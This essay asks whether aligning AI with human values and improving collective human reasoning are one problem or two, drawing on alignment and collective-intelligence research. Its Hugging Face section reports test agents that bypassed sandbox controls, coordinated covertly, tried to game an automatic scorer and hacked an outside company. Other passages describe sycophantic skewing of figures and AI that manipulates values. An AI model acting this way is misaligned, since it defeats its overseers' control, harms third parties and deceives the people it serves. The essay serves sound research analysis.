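# Whether Aligning AI with Human Values and Improving Human Collective Intelligence Are One Problem or Two

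## What the two problems are, and what would make them one

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems act according to human values. Collective intelligence is how well a group of people, from a small team to a society, forms true beliefs, makes decisions and solves problems together. Alignment research developed mostly in computer science, and research on collective intelligence mostly in psychology and the study of organisations. Some writers now hold that the two are a single problem, or at least that nobody will solve one without the other (the joint view). Others hold that people can state, work on and solve either one while the other remains unsolved (the separable view). The answer affects practical choices, such as whether a project to improve public debate counts as work on AI safety, and whether a company whose AI reliably does what its users want has finished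 aligning it.

### Alignment

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) briefly describes the two stages of training a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a document, but it is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate preference model learns to predict their picks, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the preference model. In a variant called Constitutional AI, an AI model compares the answers, guided by a short list of written principles. In both methods, the training signal ultimately comes from human judgement,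 either that of the raters or that of whoever wrote the principles.

Those judgements differ widely. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in even 25%. Even among the people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sourced claims, some expert opinion, and some a willingness to state unpopular views. The answers were short and came from English-speaking crowdworkers, so they show what was on people's minds but may not show what they would say after thinking longer. A preference model reduces all these differences to one score.

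"In accordance with human values" is also only one of several standards that researchers use. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes over a list from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: an AI might answer to people's instructions, their intentions, their preferences, their interests or their values. An assistant that deletes the wrong folder because its user mistyped the name has followed an instruction and missed an intention. A system that helps a gambler place bets faster satisfies a preference and probably harms an interest. (Intent alignment, the narrower property that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, sits near the start of the list.)

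The word "alignment" hides a second kind of variety too. Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems, each of which somebody calls "the alignment problem":

- P1: keeping AI agents from taking over when they come to optimise for something of their own
- P2: making the reasoning of AI systems intelligible to people
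- P3: getting AI systems to solve problems well, as a user or designer specified them
- P4: making sure that AI strengthens human agency and does not wear it away
- P5: getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function, meaning a measure of how much people value each possible outcome
- P6: making sure that AI leads to good results for society as a whole and over the long term

Grietzer complains that people switch between these without noticing. Anyone who treats one item as central is relying on a theory, usually unstated, about how the other five depend on it. An engineer who makes a model more reliable at its tasks (P3) may call this alignment work, while a researcher worried about takeover (P1) considers it ordinary product development. They can't settle their disagreement until each explains how progress on reliability affects the risk of takeover.

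The same slide can happen in the dispute between the joint and the separable view. One can describe success at P3 without mentioning how societies reason, but it is hard to see how one could do that for P6, since a society's long-term condition includes how it governs itself. So two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether alignment and collective intelligence are one problem, because one has P3 in mind and the other has P6. "Alignment" as defined above falls between the two. It requires more than P3, because a system can do a specified task well and still harm what people care about, and less than P6, because it concerns how AI systems act and not how the world turns out.

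### Collective intelligence

The best-known attempt to measure collective intelligence uses a method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists take the statistical factor behind this pattern as a measure of general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups show the same pattern. They defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks and tested 699 people in groups of two to five.

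In the first of their two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single general factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18%. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The group's score on the general factor predicted its result (a correlation of 0.52), but the average intelligence of its members did not significantly predict it. In the second study, of 152 groups, the general factor accounted for 44% of the variation. A stricter extraction method lowered its share to 31% in the first study and 35% in the second, which left it dominant but less strikingly so.

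Woolley and colleagues also found that groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women did better too, largely because the women in the sample scored higher on the eye-reading test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not help.

Other researchers have disputed nearly every part of this. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They added that participants who made little effort and the nested structure of the data may have inflated the correlations. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support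 the claim of inflation. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, then pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that this pool included only the team's own studies, which all used the same battery of tests, and left out the published work that had reached other conclusions. In their own small experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one.

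The claim that a group's ability has little to do with how clever its members are has held up worst in work by other teams. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave 105 pairs of students problems with a single correct answer. Individual intelligence correlated strongly (0.65) with the pair's score. Sensitivity to emotion still helped, but equal turns at talking did not. Pairs differ from larger groups, and problems with one right answer leave less room for group process to matter, so both results may be correct for their own kind of task. The original team has also changed its view. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) went back to the 22 studies and now favour a layered model in which collective memory, attention and reasoning are separate components.

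Both sides of this dispute have measured small groups of people working together for a few hours, and that matters more to the question of one problem or two than which side is right. Nobody has a comparable score for a parliament or a country, so writers who speak of raising a society's collective intelligence are extending the concept well past the data. The dispute does give a reason to doubt that collective intelligence is a single quantity that goes up or down, because a group may be good at some parts of it and bad at others.

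*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026), a simulation study, uses four kinds of group task from the research literature: generating solutions, choosing among alternatives, coordinating actions that depend on one another, and negotiating between competing objectives. A group can choose badly because it has its facts wrong. It can also have its facts right and still fail to coordinate or strike a bargain, as when every fishing village knows that the stock is collapsing and every boat goes out anyway. Better information helps with collective epistemics, the part of collective intelligence that concerns finding out what is true, but it may do nothing to fix failures of coordination or bargaining.

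### Four meanings of "one problem"

A person who says that alignment and collective intelligence are one problem may be making any of four claims.

*They have the same goal.* Both kinds of work aim at a world that goes well by human standards, but sharing such a broad goal does little to make them one problem. Vaccination and road safety require different expertise even though both aim to reduce early deaths.

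*One is part of the definition of the other.* If alignment means acting in accordance with human values, and if people work out their values by arguing and living together, then the target of alignment is partly a product of collective reasoning. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that preferences change, partly through people's dealings with AI, so the target is neither fixed nor independent of the system being aligned. Alignment can also be part of the definition of collective intelligence. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, treat AI systems as possible members of a group as well as tools for it. On that view, how an AI behaves is part of how intelligent the group is.

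*One cannot be solved in practice without the other.* In this case the two problems are distinct in principle, but failing to solve one causes failure at the other. For example, raters who judge badly may produce badly trained models, or a society that cannot hold its companies to account may get whatever AI the companies find it profitable to build. This dependence is causal, so it can be stronger or weaker, and it can hold in only one direction.

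*The same methods work on both.* Voting theory, for example, is about how to combine many people's conflicting preferences, and researchers have begun to apply it to training AI. Sharing methods is a good reason for researchers in the two fields to read each other's papers, but it isn't a good reason to call them one field.

Someone who thinks the two problems are separable can accept that they share a goal and methods without weakening that view. The dispute is over the definition and whether one problem depends on the other in practice.

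### The test of separability

We can test both claims by asking whether either problem could be solved while the other stays unsolved. If that would be a contradiction, the problems are one by definition. If it is conceivable but could hardly ever happen, they are two problems that people must solve together. If it could easily happen, the separable view is right.

The test works only if the standard for alignment is set before anyone looks at the results. Großmann points out that if people treat every harmful outcome as proof of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure. An aligned system can be involved in an accident, and a misaligned one can happen to do no harm. Otherwise, any disaster that a foolish group brought on itself with an AI's help would count as the AI's misalignment, and the joint view would seem right only because of how misalignment was defined.

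Suppose that a city on a river mouth has to choose a flood defence. The council can raise the wall along the centre, build a movable barrier across the river mouth, or buy out a low-lying district and let it flood. It uses an AI adviser to estimate flood levels, cost the three options and go through the residents' letters. Suppose, for now, that the residents' values are clear. They want to protect lives first and homes second, and to share the burden fairly between districts. The adviser is aligned if it acts according to those values, which includes being candid about its uncertainty.

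In the first case, the adviser is aligned and the council reasons well. The adviser warns that the river gauge records go back only forty years, so any estimate of rare floods is unreliable. The councillors ask what a larger flood would do, choose the barrier and pay for a margin of safety. A storm may still exceed that margin, because neither alignment nor collective intelligence eliminates bad luck or gaps in the data.

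The city can flood even if the adviser does its job. The adviser's report might state that a low wall would hold back a "hundred-year flood", and explain that a larger flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, or about 40% over fifty years. But two councillors do all the talking, the rest are reassured by the words "hundred years", and the council votes for the low wall. This is a failure of collective epistemics. The council could also get every figure right, agree that the barrier is best, and build nothing because no district will accept its share of the cost, which is a failure of coordination. Finally, the councillors could approve the adviser's recommendation without reading it. If it happens to be a good one, the city stays dry, but the councillors are relying on an authority they cannot check (epistemic dependence), and their own judgment contributed nothing to the result.

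If the adviser is misaligned but the council reasons well, the outcome depends on what the council can check. Suppose the adviser's training rewarded answers that clients liked, and it skews its figures in favour of the wall because the mayor has praised the wall in public. This is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to tell users what they want to hear. A careful council hires a hydrologist, finds that the two sets of figures differ, and drops the adviser, having spent some months and a fee. But if the skew is buried in a simulation that nobody in the city has the skill to examine, the councillors will deliberate patiently and fairly from false premises and wrongly choose the wall.

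When the adviser is misaligned and the council reasons badly, the adviser gives the council the shaded figures it was hoping for. The wall goes up and the low-lying district floods. Before the flood, the council may even have rated the adviser highly, and if the developer trains on such ratings, the next version will flatter more. Fixing only the adviser would leave a council that misreads honest figures, while a council that reasons well might still not notice that a misaligned adviser had shaded its figures.

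None of the four cases contains a contradiction, so in the story alignment and collective intelligence are two things. But this relies on a large assumption, that the residents' values were clear before the council met. Many residents may have no settled view on how much an old neighbourhood is worth against the cost of saving it until they have argued about it, and a city that reasons badly will argue about it badly. It is then unclear what an aligned adviser to that city would be aligned with. Grietzer raises a related technical doubt about what he calls content indifference, the assumption that engineers can perfect a method for giving an AI values while others decide separately which values to give it. He grants that a fully general method may exist, but finds it equally plausible that some values are easy to instil with one training method and hardly possible with another. The choice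 of method would then already narrow the choice of values.

The four cases also leave out where the adviser came from. A muddled council with an aligned adviser is easy to imagine, but whether a muddled society could have built that adviser depends on the people who train, check and regulate such systems, and none of them appear in the story.

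## The case for two problems: an AI can faithfully serve people who reason badly

The flooding city's adviser was easy to call aligned only while the residents' values were clear. One solution is to require less of the adviser before calling it aligned. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he called this property intent alignment. It depends on the AI's motives, not on its knowledge, its competence or its operator's wisdom.

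Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know H well enough to see that H would mind it. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant more would make them better at the job but not more aligned in Christiano's sense.

By this definition, the adviser was aligned even with the council that misread its report and voted for the low wall, because it was trying throughout to do what the councillors wanted. Christiano likewise separates the alignment problem, which is getting an AI to try to do the right thing, from the problem of figuring out which thing is right. A well-motivated AI, like a well-motivated person, may fail at the second.

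### Apples and oranges

The phrase "what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* (about what is said) and *de re* (about the thing). In Christiano's example, A goes to buy apples for H because A thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do what H wants, because A's aim is "whatever H wants" and apples are A's best guess at what that is. On the de re reading, "what H wants" refers to the oranges, which A isn't trying to get. Christiano means the de dicto reading, so he counts A as aligned.

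The choice of reading determines how much human reasoning falls inside the alignment problem. On the de re reading, the city's adviser would have to be right about what the residents value, and if they can only find that out by arguing, nobody can finish aligning the adviser until they have argued. On the de dicto reading, the adviser can be aligned on the first day, provided it takes the residents' values as its target and treats its current picture of them as a guess. It should also care about improving that guess. Christiano expects an aligned AI to weigh how much a decision matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying a question would be when deciding whether to ask. It may misjudge that too and still count as aligned.

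A drawback of this boundary is that an adviser with a badly mistaken picture of the residents' values still counts as intent-aligned, even though it does not act in accordance with those values, as alignment in the broader sense requires. Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he leaves moral and psychological errors out of his own because he thinks the additional problems are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques.

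### Testing the two reasons

The claim about urgency is plausible because an assistant who is trying to please H will welcome being corrected about oranges, while a system that is trying to do something else has a reason to avoid correction. Talking to Filan, Christiano imagined a world with ten AI workers for every human, all of them "bad employees". People could not easily take the work back, since they would have nobody else to give it to and the AI workers could stop them. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation.

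But in the same interview he also worried that humanity's process of clarifying what it wants could go wrong as AI does more of the thinking. A society that took a bad path would end up happy with where it was, and nobody outside it could point out the mistake. He called this risk very similar to alignment, because people don't get many tries at either. That weakens the claim about urgency for errors that change the values people would have used to recognise them. The independent researcher Wei Dai thinks that well-motivated AI could corrupt human values, and he considers this danger comparable to the danger from badly motivated AI.

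In the discussion below the 2018 post, Christiano told Dai that his ranking was a rough quantitative judgement that depended on the facts. He guessed that work on how society's values change might be ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. He also granted that it is bad to settle research priorities by choosing a definition. New evidence could therefore reverse the ranking without making the two problems any less distinct. The urgency of the narrow problem is a reason to name it separately, but it is not evidence that the problem can be solved alone.

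The claim about techniques matters more to whether the problems are separable, and it holds up better. Developers change what an AI is trying to do by altering what training rewards, testing for cheating and monitoring the system's behaviour. Someone helping a town find out what it values has to get the quiet residents to speak and the loud ones to listen. But "totally different" is still too strong, because Christiano himself thought that research on having AI systems debate each other, which he pursued for alignment, might also make AI better at helping people with philosophical questions.

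### Serving the operator and serving everyone else

Some support for the claim about techniques comes from economics. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, classify alignment by whose goals count. An AI is *directly* aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to third parties. It is *socially* aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, accounting for the welfare of everybody it affects.

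They illustrate the difference with two developers. Ted builds a system for screening job applications and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The system infers race from names and addresses and makes biased choices anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the system doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It does so, and political polarisation rises sharply. Mark finds out and changes nothing. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what Mark wanted but harms society.

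Mark's system is probably the plainest example of an AI that serves its operator but leaves a society worse at reasoning together. If Mark had wanted to avoid polarisation, however, the same software with the same effects would have failed at direct alignment too.

Korinek and Balwit prescribe different remedies for the two cases. For direct alignment they look mainly to more robust implementation. Social alignment typically fails because individual and group goals conflict, so they turn to governance, both to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new ones for AI systems. (Users' intentions can conflict with each other as well, which no amount of loyalty to one user resolves.)

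But Korinek and Balwit's direct alignment is harder to separate from the operator's own reasoning than Christiano's intent alignment is. They divide delegation into three steps: the operator works out the goal, the operator conveys it to the AI, and the AI turns it into action. All three belong to direct alignment, and Korinek and Balwit say nobody can cleanly separate the steps in practice. A single developer like Ted works out the goal by private reflection, but a council does it by reasoning collectively, so that collective reasoning is part of the alignment problem as they define it.

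### Solving alignment without shared values

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on the risks of advanced AI, reaches separability by a different argument. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025) concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Carlsmith starts from two goals. *Safety* means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. *Benefits* means having access to the main good things such AI could do. He counts the alignment problem as solved if people achieve both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to do their best work.

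An AI could meet this standard without sharing anyone's values. Carlsmith explicitly does not require perfect motives, and a system that people could reliably control and use might qualify. Christiano's definition, by contrast, excludes methods such as locking an AI in a secure box, because a box doesn't change what the AI is trying to do.

Neither of them requires the humans to be wise. Carlsmith asks only for *access* to the benefits. People who could have used superintelligent AI to cure cancer but didn't bother would still meet that condition, as would a totalitarian regime that used the technology mostly for bad ends. His definition even allows one developer to solve alignment too late to matter, after a disastrous failure of coordination in which a less cautious competitor has already let a dangerous system loose.

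One may object that this makes the achievement rather hollow. Carlsmith would partly agree, since he says that solving the problem in his sense may not be enough. He most values safe help from AI with the transition to advanced AI, including help with governance, coordination and wise decisions. So he defines the two problems separately but hopes that solving one will help with the other.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

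An incident in July 2026 provides a real example for the view that the two problems are separable. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Copies of the models, running as separate agents, bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

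OpenAI let in three outside investigators: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks.

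Unlike the apple-buyer, which was wrong about what H wanted, these agents had the relevant fact about what OpenAI wanted and went ahead anyway, which is a very clear failure of intent alignment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training and containment. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common, and training reinforced them. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI believes they picked up the habit of messaging each other from exercises that allowed cooperation. The sandbox had unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the agents' reasoning for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

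If that account is right, the incident had little to do with unsettled human values. People did not need to deliberate to know that OpenAI did not want its agents attacking another company, and better public debate would not, by itself, have changed what the training run reinforced. But the account is OpenAI's own, and Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's report or examine the earlier training incidents. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

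On the joint view, the events of those same weeks were a failure of collective epistemics. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what it meant. They closed some holes and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. For more than a month, some people at OpenAI had the warning while others had the authority to act on it. Some of OpenAI's remedies address this directly, with clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run.

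CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. That conclusion is compatible with both readings. If the warning from May had reached the right people, OpenAI could probably have prevented the break-in, but it would still have had a model that cheats. If the model had been intent-aligned, the company's poor internal communication would have done no harm that July. These therefore look like two faults, and fixing either would probably have been enough to prevent the break-in.

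Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models, too, hacked real systems during testing. One company's internal confusion can't explain all of these incidents, though pressures the companies share might. Those who think the two problems are separate also have to concede that people chose what the training rewarded and did not notice in time what it had taught.

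### Groups that improved without AI

If the problems are separate, it should also be possible to improve collective intelligence without aligning any AI. This is the easier half of the case, because there are historical examples. From the late 1940s, medical researchers adopted the randomised controlled trial, which made it harder for their profession to keep believing in treatments that didn't work. From around 1980, airlines began to train crews so that a junior officer would speak up when the captain was making a mistake. Woolley and colleagues also tested groups made up only of people and found that they differed a good deal in how well they worked together, so there is plenty to improve by ordinary means.

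In all these examples, group members got their information from each other, from instruments and from paper. A council that gets its flood levels from an AI adviser is in a different position, because even good deliberation won't correct figures that nobody can check. How much of the old independence remains depends on how much of a group's thinking passes through AI.

### What the word was coined for

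Part of the disagreement between the two views is about which problem should be called "alignment". Christiano writes that he used to describe his narrower problem as part of "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He used "the alignment problem" to mean understanding how to build AI that shares human values, which included clarifying those values. He changed his usage when others objected to "control". He wrote that he had no strong view on which problem should be called "alignment", as long as the narrow one had a name.

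Dai objected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of this research, had used "alignment" broadly before Christiano narrowed it. He cited a definition from Arbital, a website that hosted much of MIRI's explanatory writing, under which alignment covered all research into making advanced AI produce good outcomes in the real world. MIRI's older term, "Friendliness", had also included understanding people's values better. Christiano answered that MIRI had first used "aligned" to describe a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which he took to be practically his own meaning. He added that MIRI's researchers nearly always explained alignment as pointing an AI in the intended direction, and that almost everyone listed as working on alignment was working on the narrow problem.

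Both had evidence, and the early usage seems to have been inconsistent. Each said he would accept "beneficial AI" for the broad problem and "alignment" for the narrow one if everyone else switched too. Other people didn't switch, as Grietzer's list of six alignment problems shows.

### What "wants" leaves open

In the argument over the word, Dai also raised a problem with the definition. He pointed out that H may be wrong about H's own values, and asked whether an AI that helps H act on that mistake is aligned. Christiano replied that by "want" he had meant an idealisation that is hard to define, not a passing wish. In his post, he had already called "what H wants" more problematic than "trying", and had said that clarifying it was part of the alignment problem.

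Idealised values look like a problem for the separable view. They are what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected well, so an AI that has to serve them seems to need a standard for good reasoning, which the narrow definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

The de dicto reading offers a reply. An AI can aim at whatever people would want after good reflection and learn the details as it goes, just as a traveller in a new country can sincerely try to obey the local law without knowing what it is.

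The reply only partly succeeds, because people may still be working out what they value, whereas the law is already written when the traveller arrives.

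## The case for one problem: human values are still being worked out, and people do this together

An AI can aim at whatever people would want after good reflection, but that helps only if reflection gets them somewhere. Many who think alignment and collective intelligence are one problem start here. Their argument comes in pieces from several writers, and it fits together in four steps:

1. Aligning an AI with human values requires a target, something that counts as those values.
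2. The values people hold now can't be the target, because they are incomplete and partly mistaken.
3. People fill the gaps and correct the mistakes by reflecting together. They argue, try things out and live with the results.
4. So the target, or at least anyone's chance of finding it, depends on how good that shared reflection is.

If all four hold, a society that reasons badly together cannot finish aligning its AI, however good its engineers are.

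Premise 2 is hard to deny. An AI perfectly aligned with the prevailing values of 1750 would have helped run slave plantations, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first without errors of that size. The word "together" matters in premise 3. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe that most technical discussion concerns one person and one AI agent, and ask for serious thought about social value alignment too. The residents of the flooding city can't each decide in private how to divide the burden fairly, because they have to be able to defend the division to each other.

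Premise 4 is less clear than it looks, because reflection might discover values or partly create them. In a 2018 discussion with Wei Dai, Paul Christiano described the issue as society's values evolving over time, with people having preferences about how they evolve. Dai objected that mathematicians would never describe mathematics that way. They want true beliefs, and any preference they have about how their beliefs change is a guess about how to reach the truth.

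If Dai's comparison is right, the values that alignment aims at exist before anyone finds them. Alignment and collective reasoning are then two problems, though in practice success at one depends on the other. If reflection partly creates those values, the two are closer to being one problem by definition. But it is then harder to explain what a society that reflects badly has got wrong, because whatever values it ends up with are still its own.

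### Yudkowsky and Gabriel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made an early form of the argument in 2004 with a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. He suggested that a very powerful AI should work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wanted to be, and had grown up further together. It would act on these extrapolated wishes rather than people's present ones, and would hold back where the extrapolated wishes conflicted. One of his aims was to stop a small team of programmers from permanently imposing its own morality on everyone.

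This definition includes collective reflection, in the words about growing up together, but the reflection is hypothetical and the AI does it. A society that argues badly could still have an excellent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore keeps the first three premises but offers a way around the fourth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, cite it as an example of an indirect target, which describes the right values without listing them and leaves the ethical theorising to the AI.

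In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values in an AI so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. He questions what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical part first and load whatever values people choose later. Grietzer has a related doubt about content indifference. Gabriel's example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A moral theory based on maximising something, such as utilitarianism, fits this design easily, but rights fit it badly because they forbid certain acts even when those acts would raise the total.

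Language models have weakened the example since 2020. A developer using Constitutional AI can state a right in plain English in the list of principles, though the trained model may still violate it.

Gabriel's other point, which has held up better, is that researchers can't avoid choosing values by having AI infer them from what people do, as some had hoped. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour counts, and whether to leave out sociopaths and fanatics. People can also be mistaken, so data about what they do or believe can't by itself show what an AI ought to do. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, which makes a collective procedure part of the alignment problem. He doesn't conclude that humanity has to find the true morality first. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025),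 a review of the field, calls the technical and normative parts "two sides of the same coin" and finds that researchers have seldom turned the normative part into procedures anyone could carry out.

However, the claim that the two parts interact is weaker than the joint view. An architect's choice of materials limits the shapes a client can ask for, but the client can still decide what they want after the architect has learned to build.

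### Whether alignment can come first and values later

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, asks Gabriel's question about superintelligent AI. Some of his colleagues hope to find a general method for getting a powerful AI to do anything at all safely, and they could then point the AI at human values. Their standard test, which comes from Yudkowsky, is whether an AI can put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the level of cells, but not molecules, without killing everyone as a side effect.

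Armstrong thinks a machine that passed would already have learned human values. Anything so powerful changes the world, so it has to avoid large or dangerous changes, and what counts as large or dangerous depends on what people care about. He imagines an AI that calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits in a billion years. In terms of the mass involved, killing every human being would be a far smaller change. An AI with the wrong idea of "large" might accept the deaths to restore the balance.

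Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that this establishes very little. He argued that any capable AI will know a great deal about human values, as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already did. To be safe, an AI needs to behave as a well-motivated human assistant would, asking when it is unsure and explaining truthfully what each option would lead to. Shah accepts that alignment has a target but rejects the demanding version of premise 1, on which engineers must work out the whole target before the AI is safe.

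Shah seems right about the strawberries, since nobody is still working out whether people mind being killed more than they mind a shifted orbit. The joint view needs cases in which the values themselves are unsettled, and Dai gave one. A friend sends you a new moral argument, and your AI suspects that a hostile AI has manipulated the friend. Shah answered that your AI should tell you its worry, make sure you understand the risk, and let you decide. Dai replied that people who read such messages may end up corrupted, while cautious people who discard them will lose touch with everyone else's moral thinking. Both outcomes harm the shared reflection in premise 3, even though every user in the example has an AI that is trying to help.

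### How well-meaning AI could corrupt values

That example reflects a general worry that Dai takes from machine learning. An image classifier can be nearly perfect on ordinary photographs and fail absurdly on an adversarial example, a picture that someone has altered in ways no person would notice. It can also fail under distributional shift, when its inputs merely drift away from those in its training data. Dai sees no reason to think human values are different. He suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations.

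An AI could push people out of that region while trying to help. It might give them so much power, or change their circumstances so much, that their moral development can't keep up. It might invent pleasures that part of their motivation can't resist, as video games and social media already do in a milder way. Or, at their own request, it might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai's strongest point is that an AI searching for what people most want is also, in effect, searching for adversarial examples to their values. If the city's adviser tries a thousand versions of a flood plan on the residents and keeps the one they like best, it may have found the best plan or the wording that gets past their judgement, and their approval would look the same either way.

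Deliberate manipulation would make this worse. An AI can learn to change people's values because it is easy to check whether a person has changed. Teaching an AI to defend people against manipulation is harder, because nobody can say exactly what separates manipulation from useful information. People with simple, fixed values also have an advantage, since they can tell their AI to block every message that might change their minds, while people who are unsure of their values and hope to learn need to stay open to some of those messages.

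One reader asked how a value system could be wrong in this way, given that for alignment purposes the values are the ground truth. Dai answered that a person's responses to unfamiliar situations may be close to random, and that it doesn't seem right to treat random responses as someone's real values and maximise them. Shah objected that people can also reason explicitly, which has worked well in settings very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that gut feeling and explicit reasoning check each other, but doubted that this check would be enough against strong optimisation. He gave cults and Nazism as cases where even human persuaders had overcome it.

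### Lock-in through feedback

Dai described possibilities but did not measure them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to model one such process and look for it in data. Language models learn what people believe, repeat it to them, and then learn again from the people who heard it. Qiu and colleagues suspect this loop will entrench existing beliefs until a population can no longer correct them.

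Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI's only information is the people's beliefs, to which it gives weight λ₁. It broadcasts the combined estimate, and the people give that estimate weight λ₂. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own opinion. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become overconfident. They then report their beliefs to the AI, which passes the exaggerated confidence on to everyone.

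What happens next depends on how much confidence survives one trip round the loop. Confidence that leaves the AI reaches each of N − 1 people multiplied by λ₂ and comes back multiplied by λ₁, so a full trip multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily. Early errors then drown out later measurements, and with probability 1 the group never reaches the truth. In simulations, a product of 0.9 led to the truth and a product of 1.1 led to a confident false answer every time. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. (Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large population doesn't guarantee lock-in.)

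Nobody in the model, including the AI, means any harm, which supports Dai's claim that a well-meaning system can spoil the process by which people correct themselves. But the model also suggests an engineering remedy. A developer could lower λ₁ by discounting opinions the AI had shaped, without making any user wiser. More conversation among people would not help by itself. People in the model never talk to one another, and if they trusted each other's opinions and double counted in the same way, that could only strengthen the loop. They would need to keep track of where opinions came from, which is a skill of collective epistemics, but a rather specific one.

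Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in natural language. A hundred copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four topics taken from a Reddit debate forum, and another copy played an expert who only summarised what the hundred believed. On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. The hundred copies were told how much to trust the expert and received no new evidence, so the result shows how lock-in could happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

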